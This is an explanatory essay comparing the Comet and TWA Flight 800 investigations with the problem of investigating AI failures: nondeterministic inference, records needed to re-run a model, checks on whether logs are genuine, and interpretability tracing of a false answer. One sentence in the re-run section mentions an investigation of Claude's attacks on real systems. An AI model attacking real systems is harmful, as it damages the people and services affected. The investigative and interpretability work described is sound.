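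G-ALYU's cabin failed in late June after about 3,060 real and simulated flights. The split began at a corner of the left forward escape hatch, a window that doubled as an emergency exit. Algae in the water had discoloured part of the fracture, so the crack must have been open for several cycles before the cabin failed. The failure came during one of the proof tests, but the court thought the cabin would have failed after a few more normal cycles anyway.

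Nobody had expected a Comet cabin to fail so early, and from then on the investigation focused mainly on cabin fatigue. After de Havilland repaired the test cabin, RAE engineers attached strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, around the windows. From the readings, they estimated a stress of about 297 megapascals (MPa) at the edge of the skin under normal cabin pressure. The metal broke at about 450 MPa. De Havilland's figure of 193 MPa was an average over several centimetres of skin, so it understated the peak stress.

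### Why the maker's own test had misled

De Havilland's cabin section had lasted 18,000 cycles, nearly six times as long as G-ALYU, probably because the company had also used that section for strength tests and had twice raised it to double the normal pressure.

At that pressure the metal at the most heavily loaded points stretched permanently, while the skin around it stayed elastic. When the pressure was released, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal. Every later cycle had to overcome this compression before it could put those points in tension, so their peak stress was lower than in a new cabin. Shot peening protects a metal surface in a similar way. A test meant to prove the cabin's strength had made it more resistant to fatigue than the Comets in service. G-ALYU had never gone above one and a third times normal pressure.

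The court called this at least a partial explanation, though it could not be proved directly. The section also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which may have changed the stress around them. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* reports that a 1956 British rule required manufacturers to fatigue-test a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests.

Proof tests could not have found the problem either. G-ALYY passed one on 15 February 1954, less than two months before it was lost. Such a test showed that the cabin could hold the pressure that day, but not how many more flights it would survive.

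### What the tank could not show

G-ALYU was a different aircraft from the two that crashed, and it failed at a different opening. It lasted about 3,000 flights, compared with 1,290 for G-ALYP and 900 for G-ALYY. Walter Tye, the chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, doubted that fatigue could explain both losses, because if about 3,000 flights was a typical life, two aircraft were unlikely to fail after only about 1,000.

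The court noted, however, that a single test could not show whether a life was typical. Percy Walker, the head of the RAE's structures department, was not surprised by the differences between the three lives. Nominally identical structures under high stress can differ in life by a factor of at least nine, and these three differed by a factor of just over three. The three lives were therefore compatible with a common cause, but that doesn't make a common cause likely. Walker's comparison also assumes that G-ALYY failed by fatigue, which nobody had established.

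Tye accepted that the tank test showed fatigue was "possible, although on my argument not necessarily probable". He also said that fatigue would become the most probable cause if investigators could confidently eliminate all the others. The court followed this reasoning for G-ALYP, but it also had evidence from the wreckage, which showed that the cabin had failed first and that there was fatigue where the split probably began. The tank test made it believable that so small an area of fatigue could have brought down a nearly new aircraft.

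There was no such wreckage for G-ALYY. The court concluded only that it was "at least possible" that the cause was the same, and Hansard (1955), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that the minister repeated that wording to the House of Commons. Later accounts often overstate this finding. According to the FAA page, for example, the investigators concluded that the cause was "most likely the same".

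The simulated flights also put less stress on the aircraft than real ones, because they left out engine vibration and the loads of take-off and landing. Walker estimated that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service. The RAE later tested a third Comet, G-ALYR, with cabin pressure alone. In *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (1962), Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris report that it first failed after about twice as many cycles as G-ALYU, and that its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. They concluded that simplified loads tend to overstate an aircraft's life. But with only two aircraft, some of the difference could be ordinary variation.

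### Were the square windows to blame?

Neither of the Comet failures with a known origin began at an ordinary passenger window, as Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out. G-ALYP's began at an ADF window and G-ALYU's at an escape hatch. The popular account blames the crashes on square-cornered windows, but the corners of the passenger windows had a radius of 7.6 centimetres.

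Atkinson and colleagues estimated that the stress at the corners of the openings was two to three times the level elsewhere in the fuselage. But at all 16 corners that cracked on G-ALYR, the cracks started at rivet holes rather than at the edge of the opening, where the measured stress was highest. The stress in the skin at the outer row of rivets was only about half as high, but a countersunk hole might triple it locally. The highest stress would then have been at the rivets that held the window's reinforcement. These cracks were also hard to catch, because about 90% of a crack's life had passed by the time it was 6 millimetres long.

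The passenger windows are a poor explanation for G-ALYP's failure after only 1,290 flights, because G-ALYR's first window crack did not appear until 5,248 cycles. Withey looked for another factor by examining a replica of G-ALYP's fatigue surface under an electron microscope. The replica showed a probable manufacturing flaw extending about 1.5 millimetres from a bolt hole, which was about 90 millimetres from the ADF window. A reinforcing plate hid the crack as it grew towards the window.

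Withey then estimated how long a crack would take to grow from that flaw. Using the tank tests, he fitted the growth law from the earlier sections with an exponent of 5. Adding up the growth from an initial length a₀ to a final length a₁ gives

N = (2/3)(a₀^(−3/2) − a₁^(−3/2)) / (1.5 × 10⁻⁴¹ σ⁵ π^(5/2))

with lengths in metres and the stress σ in pascals. For a crack growing from 1.5 to 165 millimetres at 128 MPa, the answer is 1,272 flights, remarkably close to the actual 1,290.

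The agreement depends heavily on the assumed flaw size and stress. With an initial flaw of 1 millimetre the same equation gives about 2,300 flights, and with 2 millimetres about 830. The 128 MPa is a stress calculated for a plain cylinder. The RAE had measured about 69 MPa in the general skin, which would raise the result to about 28,000 flights. Withey (1997), in *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I*, had estimated the initial flaw at only about 0.1 millimetres, which would give about 74,000 flights in the later equation. The flaw seen under the microscope is therefore better evidence than the calculated life.

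Withey puts much of the blame on punching rivets through the skin, which left small cracks around the holes. The hole that failed on G-ALYP held a bolt, so for that aircraft the evidence against punched rivets is indirect. Alfred Murphy, a metallurgist who testified in 1954, thought it unnecessary to pursue "the last final speck" that started the crack. He believed the stress around the openings was so high that almost any small flaw would have started one, and that the remedy was to lower the stress.

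De Havilland proposed thicker skin and redesigned windows. The Comet 4, which entered service in 1958, also had fewer rivets around its windows. Because the company reduced both the stress and the opportunities for flaws, the later aircraft's record can't show which reduction mattered more.

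## How TWA Flight 800 was rebuilt without finding what ignited the fuel

The Comet investigators recovered about 70% of an aircraft and found where its cabin had probably begun to split. Four decades later, the NTSB recovered more than 95% of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, and traced its break-up to one fuel tank, but could not determine what had ignited the vapour inside.

TWA Flight 800 left New York for Paris on the evening of 17 July 1996. Twelve minutes later, at about 4,200 metres, it exploded and fell into the Atlantic off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. According to the NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over The Atlantic Ocean, Trans World Airlines Flight 800* (2000), the probable cause was an explosion of fuel vapour in the centre wing tank, which lies between the wings beneath the cabin floor. The most likely source of ignition was a short circuit outside the tank, but the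 investigators were not certain.

### Where the pieces fell

The wreckage covered an area about 6 kilometres long and nearly as wide. Crews searched it with sonar, laser scanners and remotely operated vehicles. Divers brought up much of the wreckage, and trawlers later dragged the seabed for what remained. The work took more than ten months. Crews usually tagged each piece on the ship with the place where they had found it, and if a piece later broke, its fragments kept the same position. Most positions were accurate to about 100 metres. As in the Comet search, the first parts to come off were likely to lie farthest back along the flight path. Investigators divided the seabed into three zones:

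| Zone | Main contents | Signs of fire |
|---|---|---|
| Red, nearest New York | Fuselage just ahead of the wings, front parts of the wing's centre section | Light soot on some pieces |
| Yellow, inside the red zone | Nose of the aircraft | None |
| Green, farthest east | Wings, engines, rear fuselage, most of the tank | Heavy soot, melted aluminium |

The NTSB estimated when each piece had come off by calculating its path through the wind that evening. The path depends on the ballistic coefficient, W/(C_D A), where W is the piece's weight, A its area and C_D a drag factor for its shape. An engine has a higher coefficient than a scrap of insulation, so it falls faster and drifts less. The calculations showed that the red-zone pieces came off in the first few seconds and the nose soon afterwards. The rest of the aircraft flew on for nearly 40 seconds before the wing's centre section failed.

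The calculated separation times for two pieces were before the aircraft's last radar reply, which conflicted with the flight recorder data. The NTSB concluded that these pieces had not followed simple ballistic paths, so it checked the order of events against the wreckage itself.

### The first fracture

In a hangar at Calverton, on Long Island, investigators laid the pieces out on floor grids based on Boeing's drawings. They built several small reconstructions, and in spring 1997 they assembled 28 metres of the fuselage around the tank on a steel frame.

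Investigators sorted the cracks in the fuselage skin by the shape of their edges. An early crack, formed while the pieces on either side are still in line, leaves flat edges. Once the surrounding structure has shifted, cracks leave bent or torn edges. Only a few cracks were early ones, all on pieces from the red zone. Chevron marks and the pattern of cracking between rivet holes showed which way these cracks had run. They had started in the belly, at the front spar, a wall across the front of the wing's centre section.

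The tank's front wall was a beam a short distance behind the front spar, with an empty bay between them. The beam had broken along its top edge and swung forward, hinged at the bottom, striking a stiffener under the roof of the bay as it moved. If the roof had been in its normal position, the beam would have left a mark 46 millimetres above the stiffener's lower edge. The mark was only 23 millimetres above the edge in the middle, and higher towards the sides. The middle of the roof must therefore have bulged upwards by about 23 millimetres before the beam hit the stiffener, as it would if pressure in the tank were pushing it up.

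The beam then hit the front spar about 30 centimetres below the top. The position of the marks it left showed that the front spar was still in place when the beam hit it, so the beam had broken first.

Two full water bottles, together weighing more than 1.3 tonnes, were fixed to the middle of the front spar, and the spar bulged forward on both sides of them. A crack ran from the spar into the belly and around a large panel, in about 24 milliseconds by one calculation. The panel fell away, the cabin depressurized through the hole, and the nose bent down and broke off. The damage was nearly the same on the left and right, which fits gas pressure better than a blast from one side.

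Investigators used soot to work out when the large fire developed. The nose had none and the red-zone pieces had little, so the fire must have developed after they separated. Its fuel probably came from a tank in the right wing. Investigators also found fatigue cracks up to 37 millimetres long near the front spar, but concluded that the break-up had merely exposed them.

### Testing for a bomb or a missile

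Many people suspected an attack, partly because the aircraft broke up without warning and the United States was about to host the Olympic Games. A bomb or missile fragment could have ignited the fuel tank, so evidence that the tank exploded did not rule out an attack.

Investigators found 196 small holes that a fast fragment might have made. For comparison, Boeing fired fragments at metal plates like those in the aircraft. Fast fragments splashed metal back around the entry hole and melted its walls, but hardly bent the surrounding sheet. Slow ones bent the sheet and left no splash. Of the 196 holes, 194 lacked the signs of a fast fragment. The other two, each about 5 millimetres wide, had features of both fast and slow impacts. The directions of these two holes showed that the objects that made them had not come from a single point or from outside the aircraft.

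The reconstruction was especially valuable here because it was so complete. The largest piece of skin still missing near the tank was about 30 centimetres square, and the frames behind the gaps had no holes through them. Medical examiners found no group of victims with blast injuries. No radar track led to the aircraft. The noise at the end of the cockpit recording rose and faded more slowly than the noise of the bombs on two other 747s. It was more like the noise recorded on a 747 that had lost a cargo door and on a Philippine Airlines 737 whose centre tank had exploded at Manila in 1990.

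The traces of explosives that the FBI's laboratory found on three pieces of wreckage were harder to explain. Police had used the aircraft five weeks earlier to train dogs to find explosives, and one of the training packages was cracked. But in FAA tests, residue on aircraft parts disappeared within two days in sea water, and most of the wreckage had been submerged for longer. The NTSB thought that military ships, vehicles or boots might have contaminated the pieces during or after recovery. The FAA's result also means that the lack of residue elsewhere is weak evidence against a bomb. The main evidence against one is the condition of the metal.

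### The objections

In 2013 a group that included former investigators and victims' relatives asked the NTSB to reopen the case. The NTSB rejected the request in its *Response to Petition for Reconsideration* (2014).

Witness reports were the hardest evidence to reconcile with the official account. Of 736 people whose accounts the NTSB considered, 258 described a streak of light, and 25 of those said it rose from the surface or the horizon. The NTSB attributed most of the streak sightings to the burning aircraft after the explosion. In its simulations, the aircraft climbed between about 500 and 900 metres after losing its nose, because it was suddenly lighter and its centre of gravity had moved back. Radar could not confirm the climb, since its altitude estimates could be wrong by 900 metres or more.

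One witness on a bridge described a light rising like a firework above a house. The witness's line of sight over the house crossed the aircraft's path near its last radar reply, so the witness may well have been watching the aircraft. The NTSB could not readily explain the accounts of a light rising from the surface, except as errors of memory, perception or interviewing.

The petitioners also calculated from radar echoes that debris had flown sideways faster than a fuel explosion could have thrown it. The NTSB replied that they had treated the smallest angle the radar could record as its margin of error, when the actual error was about ten times larger. No one could tell, either, whether successive echoes came from the same piece of debris.

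They also pointed to jagged "spike-tooth" fractures, which form when metal breaks very quickly. Barry Shabel, a metallurgist advising the FBI, had counted 117 of them. He expected a bomb to leave them in a cluster, but they were scattered across the aircraft, and he concluded that things other than an explosive could also produce them.

These replies address the physical objections better than they do the witness accounts. A missile would still have had to bring down the aircraft without leaving recognisable damage in a nearly complete wreck.

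### Who controlled the evidence

The witness evidence might have been better if the NTSB had collected it itself. Federal rules gave the NTSB's investigation priority, but the much larger FBI was running a parallel criminal investigation. At first the FBI did not let NTSB investigators interview witnesses or read its summaries of their accounts. FBI agents had written these summaries mostly in their own words, with no verbatim record, and had not asked the witnesses to check them. The FBI supplied the witnesses' identities about 21 months after the accident. By then the NTSB considered the original summaries more reliable than new interviews, partly because news reports and conversations could have altered people's memories.

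In 2000 Congress changed the law to specify that the FBI should take the lead when the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, finds that a crash may have been an intentional crime. A 2005 agreement between the two agencies otherwise presumes that the NTSB leads and requires the FBI to coordinate its interviews with the NTSB in advance.

The petitioners also objected that staff had changed recovery positions in the wreckage database without consulting the investigators responsible for those parts. The NTSB confirmed the changes but said they were corrections from audits of more than 4,600 entries against sonar records, videotapes and divers' logs. Because the audits did not depend on any theory of the accident, they offered some protection against adjusting positions to fit a conclusion.

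In other cases the evidence could not be checked again. Nobody had documented exactly where the three traces of explosive were. One investigator noted signs of arcing, an electrical discharge between conductors, on fuel-gauge wires from the left wing. Colleagues later could not find that part of the wire bundle, and members of the group disagreed about whether they had seen the marks.

### Looking for the spark

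Investigators used the fractures to trace the explosion to the tank, but could not tell from them where inside the tank it started. The tank had six fuel bays joined by 89 passageways, and a flame starting in one bay could spread to the others. The NTSB therefore tried to work out the starting point from the damage. Researchers measured how the fuel vapour burned and set off explosions in a quarter-scale model of the tank. Two laboratories then built computer models of the full-sized tank. One of them simulated 32 explosions with different starting points, temperatures and timings of structural failure, and analysts scored each simulation on how well it matched the damage in the wreck.

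All 32 were broadly consistent with the damage, and none fitted much better than the rest. A flame can go out as it passes through a narrow opening. This strongly affected the pressures, but the researchers could not reliably predict where it would happen. Nobody had ever tested such a tank to destruction, so Boeing could only calculate the pressures at which its walls would fail. The break-up, the fire, the sea and the recovery had also altered the damage from the first explosion.

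The experiments showed that burning vapour was powerful enough to break the front beam. Under the accident conditions, it produced peak pressures of about 270 to 360 kilopascals above the surrounding air, and Boeing estimated that the beam would fail at 140 to 170 kilopascals.

Igniting the fuel vapour took about half a joule at 40°C but less than a thousandth of that at 50°C. On a test flight that copied Flight 800's fuel, ground delay and climb, temperatures in the tank ranged from 38 to 53°C at the altitude of the explosion. A spark too weak to ignite the vapour in one part of the tank could therefore have ignited it in another.

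Investigators most suspected the fuel-gauge wiring because it ran into the tank. The gauge system normally carried very little current, but its wires shared bundles with others at higher voltages, so damaged insulation could have let a larger current in. Several anomalies suggested electrical trouble. About two minutes before the explosion, the captain remarked on a "crazy" fuel-flow reading for engine four. In the last second of the recording, some of the electrical background noise twice disappeared from the captain's channel. The cockpit gauge for the centre tank had stopped at 290 kilograms, although the refuelling gauge had shown about 136. Tests showed that a stray voltage could shift the reading that far before a circuit breaker tripped.

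Inside the tank, investigators found damaged insulation and sulphide deposits on exposed gauge wires, either of which might have allowed a spark. But they identified only about half of the centre tank's gauge wiring, and none of it had arcing marks. Two other wires from the same channel had melted copper, which could have come from arcing or from the fire. The recovered fuel pumps showed no sign of having caused the explosion, but investigators never found the motor of another pump. The short circuit was therefore a reasonable inference from indirect clues.

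More complete wreckage might not have settled the question. The 737 at Manila exploded while leaving its gate, so none of its wreckage was lost at sea, but investigators could not confirm what ignited its fuel tank either. In 1999 the FAA hired a team to look for the ignition source on Flight 800. Team member Bob Kauffman said in the University of Dayton's *Standing by findings* (2013) that the team believed it had found "a plausible cause".

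### Removing the vapour

An explosion needs both flammable vapour and something to ignite it. The FAA had assumed that the vapour in fuel tanks could always burn, and had relied on manufacturers to keep ignition sources out. Flight 800 showed the weakness of relying on that safeguard alone, whatever the ignition source was.

Investigators could explain why the fuel vapour was flammable much better than they could explain what ignited it. The centre tank was nearly empty, and air-conditioning units directly beneath it had been running for about two and a half hours at the gate. On the test flight, near the altitude of the explosion, the mass of fuel vapour in the tank reached 5.4% of the mass of air, well above the 3.2 to 3.8% needed for it to burn. In a 1979–80 study of a military 747, Boeing had found that the same units heated the tank and had recommended insulation between them. That study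 was about keeping fuel cool enough for the pumps, and Boeing's staff on the Flight 800 investigation learned of it only late in the investigation.

The NTSB recommended changes without waiting for the large reconstruction. *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean Trans World Airlines Flight 800*, an NTSB online summary, lists 1996 proposals to the FAA that included filling the empty space in fuel tanks with nitrogen, insulating tanks from hot equipment and, until aircraft could be modified, adding cooler fuel before flight. To address possible ignition sources, the NTSB later proposed inspecting wiring, separating gauge wires from powered ones, and protecting against electrical surges.

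The NTSB had also identified 25 other fuel-tank explosions or fires, which strengthened the case for action. In July 2008, twelve years after the accident, the FAA issued a rule requiring new and existing airliners to have systems that make the vapour in their tanks less likely to explode.

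## Whether a model's output can be repeated exactly

The Comet investigators had to repeat the failure on a different aircraft, and researchers studying Flight 800 exploded a quarter-scale model of the fuel tank. Investigators of an AI failure can, in principle, run the same weights on the same input. But the model may not produce the same text again, even with random sampling turned off.

### One prompt, 1,000 times

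In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which describes a simple test. Researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a version of Qwen3, a model with public weights, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They set the temperature to zero, so the software always took the most likely token. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

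All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The 992 must have differed from one another later, since no complete answer appeared more than 78 times.

The researchers then replaced the model's arithmetic routines with versions that always added numbers in the same order. This time all 1,000 answers were identical.

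### Why the answers differed

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of addition can change a total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4, 4 and 4. The exact total is 1242.

- If it adds the numbers one at a time, 1230 + 4 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230. The other two 4s disappear in the same way, and the total is 1230.
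- If it adds them in pairs, the first pair again gives 1230, but the second gives 8. The total is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

BF16, a number format that many models use, has slightly less precision than this, although chips usually keep more digits partway through a sum.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most models, and got identical results. The lab found that the order of addition was not the reason a model's output varies between runs, although many engineers had blamed it. A GPU has many cores working at once, and the order would be unpredictable if each core added its result to the total as soon as it finished. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found unpredictable ordering only in certain routines for unpacking compressed weights.

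The order usually changes because a server processes several users' requests together to save time, and the number of requests in each batch varies. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cores and a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone, the software splits its sum between the cores to keep both busy, and they compute (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each core handles whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would produce 1240 alone and 1230 in a batch of four. Users can't see how many other people are using the server, so the change looks random to them.

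Some models also send each token through only a few of their many internal parts, called experts. According to *DiFR* (2025), the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch, because each expert has limited capacity. In Cankaya's experiments, which included several models of this type, the number of other requests in the batch could matter, but their content did not.

Rounding errors rarely change which token is most likely, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show one such case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the two texts can then move further apart. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on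 a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

These differences can affect whether an answer is right. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Yuan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model on a set of competition problems, the standard deviation across these combinations was about 9 percentage points for accuracy and 9,000 tokens for response length. Both fell to zero with a more precise number format. For an agent, a different token can mean a different command, so a change in server load might cause a harmful action to appear in one run and not in the next.

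### What repeatable output costs

Batch-invariant software gives a request the same result in any batch. It is slower because it can't choose the fastest way to group each sum. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, and recommends the repeatable mode mainly for debugging.

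The mode can also slow down responses for users who don't need it. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which had to be repeatable. SGLang put the whole batch into the slower mode, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second.

Newer designs lose less speed. Zhao and colleagues' system reads each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size, so the fast routines always group the sums in the same way. It produced 15 to 324% more output than batch-invariant software. Xin and colleagues kept most of the fast routines and fixed only the few choices that depended on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose developers built batch-invariant routines into both training and use, with little loss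 of speed.

By late 2026 repeatable output was available but was not the normal way to run a model. vLLM is a popular program for running models. An older version of its *Reproducibility* documentation described repeatable scheduling on a live server as "almost impossible". vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode that works on live servers, but *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature that users must switch on. The current documentation guarantees the same results only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM.

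The existing modes also don't work equally well for every model. In *Vosti* (2026), Qin, Du and colleagues tested two configurations each of vLLM's and SGLang's repeatable modes. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison with a Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with a Gemma model. They then built a system with a computer-checked proof of repeatability, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. That proof applies to a fixed hardware configuration. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method for getting identical results on different kinds of GPU.

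Outsiders who use a commercial model over the internet have fewer options. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists the seed setting as deprecated and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature except the default, so customers can't turn off random sampling. Even for models that accept a temperature of zero, Anthropic warns that the results "will not be fully deterministic". Customers also can't re-run a model after the company withdraws it. The companies' own investigators don't face these limits, since they control the weights and the servers.

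### Three kinds of re-run

An investigator may re-run a model for three different reasons, and repeating the output exactly matters for only some of them.

The most demanding form of repetition is to regenerate the original text from the original prompt. Random sampling does not prevent this. LMSYS describes a method that calculates the random numbers from a seed attached to each request, so the same seed and the same probabilities always give the same token. Getting the same probabilities is harder. Cankaya found that ordinary software could do this if the investigator knew the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the model was divided among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size keeps changing, and recording it takes one whole number per step. In many cases, then, exact repetition fails because nobody kept the necessary records.

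Exact repetition can also show whether a company's logs are genuine. Cankaya proposes that an outside inspector recompute a random sample of them. If a share p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of k is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. The inspector would not need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, and it matched the GPUs' intermediate results exactly in tests on parts of a small model.

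In a second kind of re-run, the investigator recovers the activations by feeding the stored transcript back through the weights. Because the text already exists, the software does not choose any tokens. It needs no temperature or seed, and a rounding error can't change the text. Researchers can then use interpretability methods on the activations from any point in the transcript.

The recovered activations may still differ slightly from the originals. A model writes one token at a time, but on replay the software can process the whole transcript at once, which changes how it groups the numbers it adds. When Qin and colleagues compared the two methods on a Llama model in ordinary vLLM, the scores for the next token were identical to the last bit in only 53 of 384 cases. Cankaya measured differences of 1 to 5% in activations after a major update to Nvidia's software. Such small changes would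 probably not hide a strong pattern across many activations, but they might invalidate an explanation of why the model chose one of two nearly tied tokens.

In the third kind of re-run, the investigator runs the model many times with different seeds to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Yuan and colleagues recommend this approach, with error bars, for measuring accuracy. The formula for false records applies here too. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, an investigator who tries 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A hundred runs without the incident are therefore weak evidence that the log is wrong or that a repair worked. The investigator can also start the runs partway through the transcript, as Anthropic did when it investigated Claude's attacks on real systems.

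### What to save, and what the weights can't restore

The three kinds of re-run need different records:

| Record | To regenerate the text | To recover activations | To estimate frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full prompt, including the developer's instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens the model wrote | Only to check the result | Yes | Only to start partway |
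| Temperature and other sampling settings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seed | Yes, if sampling was on | No | No |
| Software versions and GPU type | Yes | For an exact match | Preferably |
| Batch sizes | Yes, unless the software is batch-invariant | For an exact match | No |
| Tool outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus working tools |

A customer's log may lack some of the tokens the model generated. By default, Claude Opus 5 doesn't return its written reasoning to the customer, who can request only a summary. A summary can't replace the original tokens, because the model would compute different activations for it.

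Tool outputs need to be stored separately because they come from outside the model. Xin and colleagues treat a model's output as a function of the prompt, the seed, the weights and code, the hardware and software, and the batch. A web page can influence the output only by becoming part of the prompt. The weights may reflect similar pages from training, but they don't record what a particular site returned on the day of the incident.

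If the investigator saved the site's responses, software can replay them at the same points in the run as long as the model makes the same requests. Once the model opens a different page or types a different command, there is no saved response to give it. The live site may have changed since the incident, possibly because of what the model did to it, and using it again could repeat the harm. The investigator therefore needs a copy or a simulation of the site, and the model may behave differently there.

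Another agent is even harder to restore, because it has its own weights, prompt, seed and perhaps a memory, and may belong to a different company. Investigators can replay its old messages, but they must run it too if they want its response to a new one. Any difference in one agent's output then changes the other's input, and the two can quickly depart from the original conversation. Recovering the first agent's activations avoids this problem, because it requires only the messages that agent received.

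## How a wrong answer was traced inside a language model

Anyone with a model's weights and a transcript can recover its activations, but these are only long lists of numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used them to explain a false answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their team, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

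The guess was plausible, since Karpathy works in the paper's field. The researchers wanted to know why the model had guessed instead of declining, as it had when asked about Batson. Their work is probably the closest AI counterpart to putting a fracture under a microscope. But an engineer can learn to recognise a striation on sight, whereas the researchers first had to build a tool to make the activations readable.

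### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. In most layers, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a large set of simple units called neurons works on the information at that token, each producing one number. According to Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a model usually can't be understood by finding out what each neuron responds to, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

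Suppose a layer has four neurons and each concept switches on a different pair. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts, and each neuron takes part in three. If only neurons 1 and 2 are on, we can tell which concept is present. If two concepts are present and all four neurons are on, the pairs could be 1–2 and 3–4, 1–3 and 2–4, or 1–4 and 2–3.

### Training a more readable substitute

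Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the neurons. Its units, called features, are very numerous, and training keeps most of them inactive at any moment. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token. A feature can therefore correspond to something much more specific than a neuron does. Training reduced the quantity

Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λS

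where y is the output of the model's neurons in one layer, ŷ is the substitute's version of it, and the sum runs over all layers. S is a penalty that rises as more features become active. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation less accurate.

Features come without names, so researchers label each one by looking at the passages of text where it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. For example, some features respond to mentions of Texas, and others make the model more likely to name a capital city.

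The labels given to features can be wrong. The researchers checked how Haiku's features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled some of the features. Few other subjects allow such a complete check. One feature responded when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9, but from ordinary text it had seemed to respond to any sum ending in 5.

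### From the prompt to the answer

To study a prompt, the researchers ran it through the substitute and added a correction wherever the result differed from the original model's. They also kept attention the same as in the original run. The substitute then produced exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, though possibly through different steps.

They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The contribution is the activation of the earlier feature, a, multiplied by the strength of the connection, w. The total input to a later feature is the sum of its contributions:

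h = Σ aw

If h is high enough, the later feature becomes active. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features and their contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the least influential parts. The reduced graph typically keeps about a tenth of the features and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then manually group features that have similar roles.

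Lindsey and colleagues began with a simpler question than the one about Karpathy, asking which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and its response was an apology that it could not find a record of such a person. The graph contained a group of features, which they labelled "can't answer", that promoted the apology. These features received input from others that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the model declined to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names also promoted this response.

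The same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. As an invented example, suppose the conversation format adds 6 to a "can't answer" feature and the "known answer" features subtract 8. The total is −2, so the feature stays off.

A graph normally shows only active features, so the graph for Jordan would not have shown the suppressed ones. The researchers found those by comparing the two prompts. An investigator with a single failed run would need to find a similar run that succeeded, or guess which features should have been active.

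For Batson, none of the "known answer" features found in the Jordan case were active. For Karpathy, several were, though more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers concluded that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default reply, even though the model could not name one of his papers.

### Switching features on and off

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers changed the activations of chosen features in the original model and observed the effect on its answer. They fixed the feature labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

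| Question | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not decline to answer |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
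| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" features | Eventually declines to answer |

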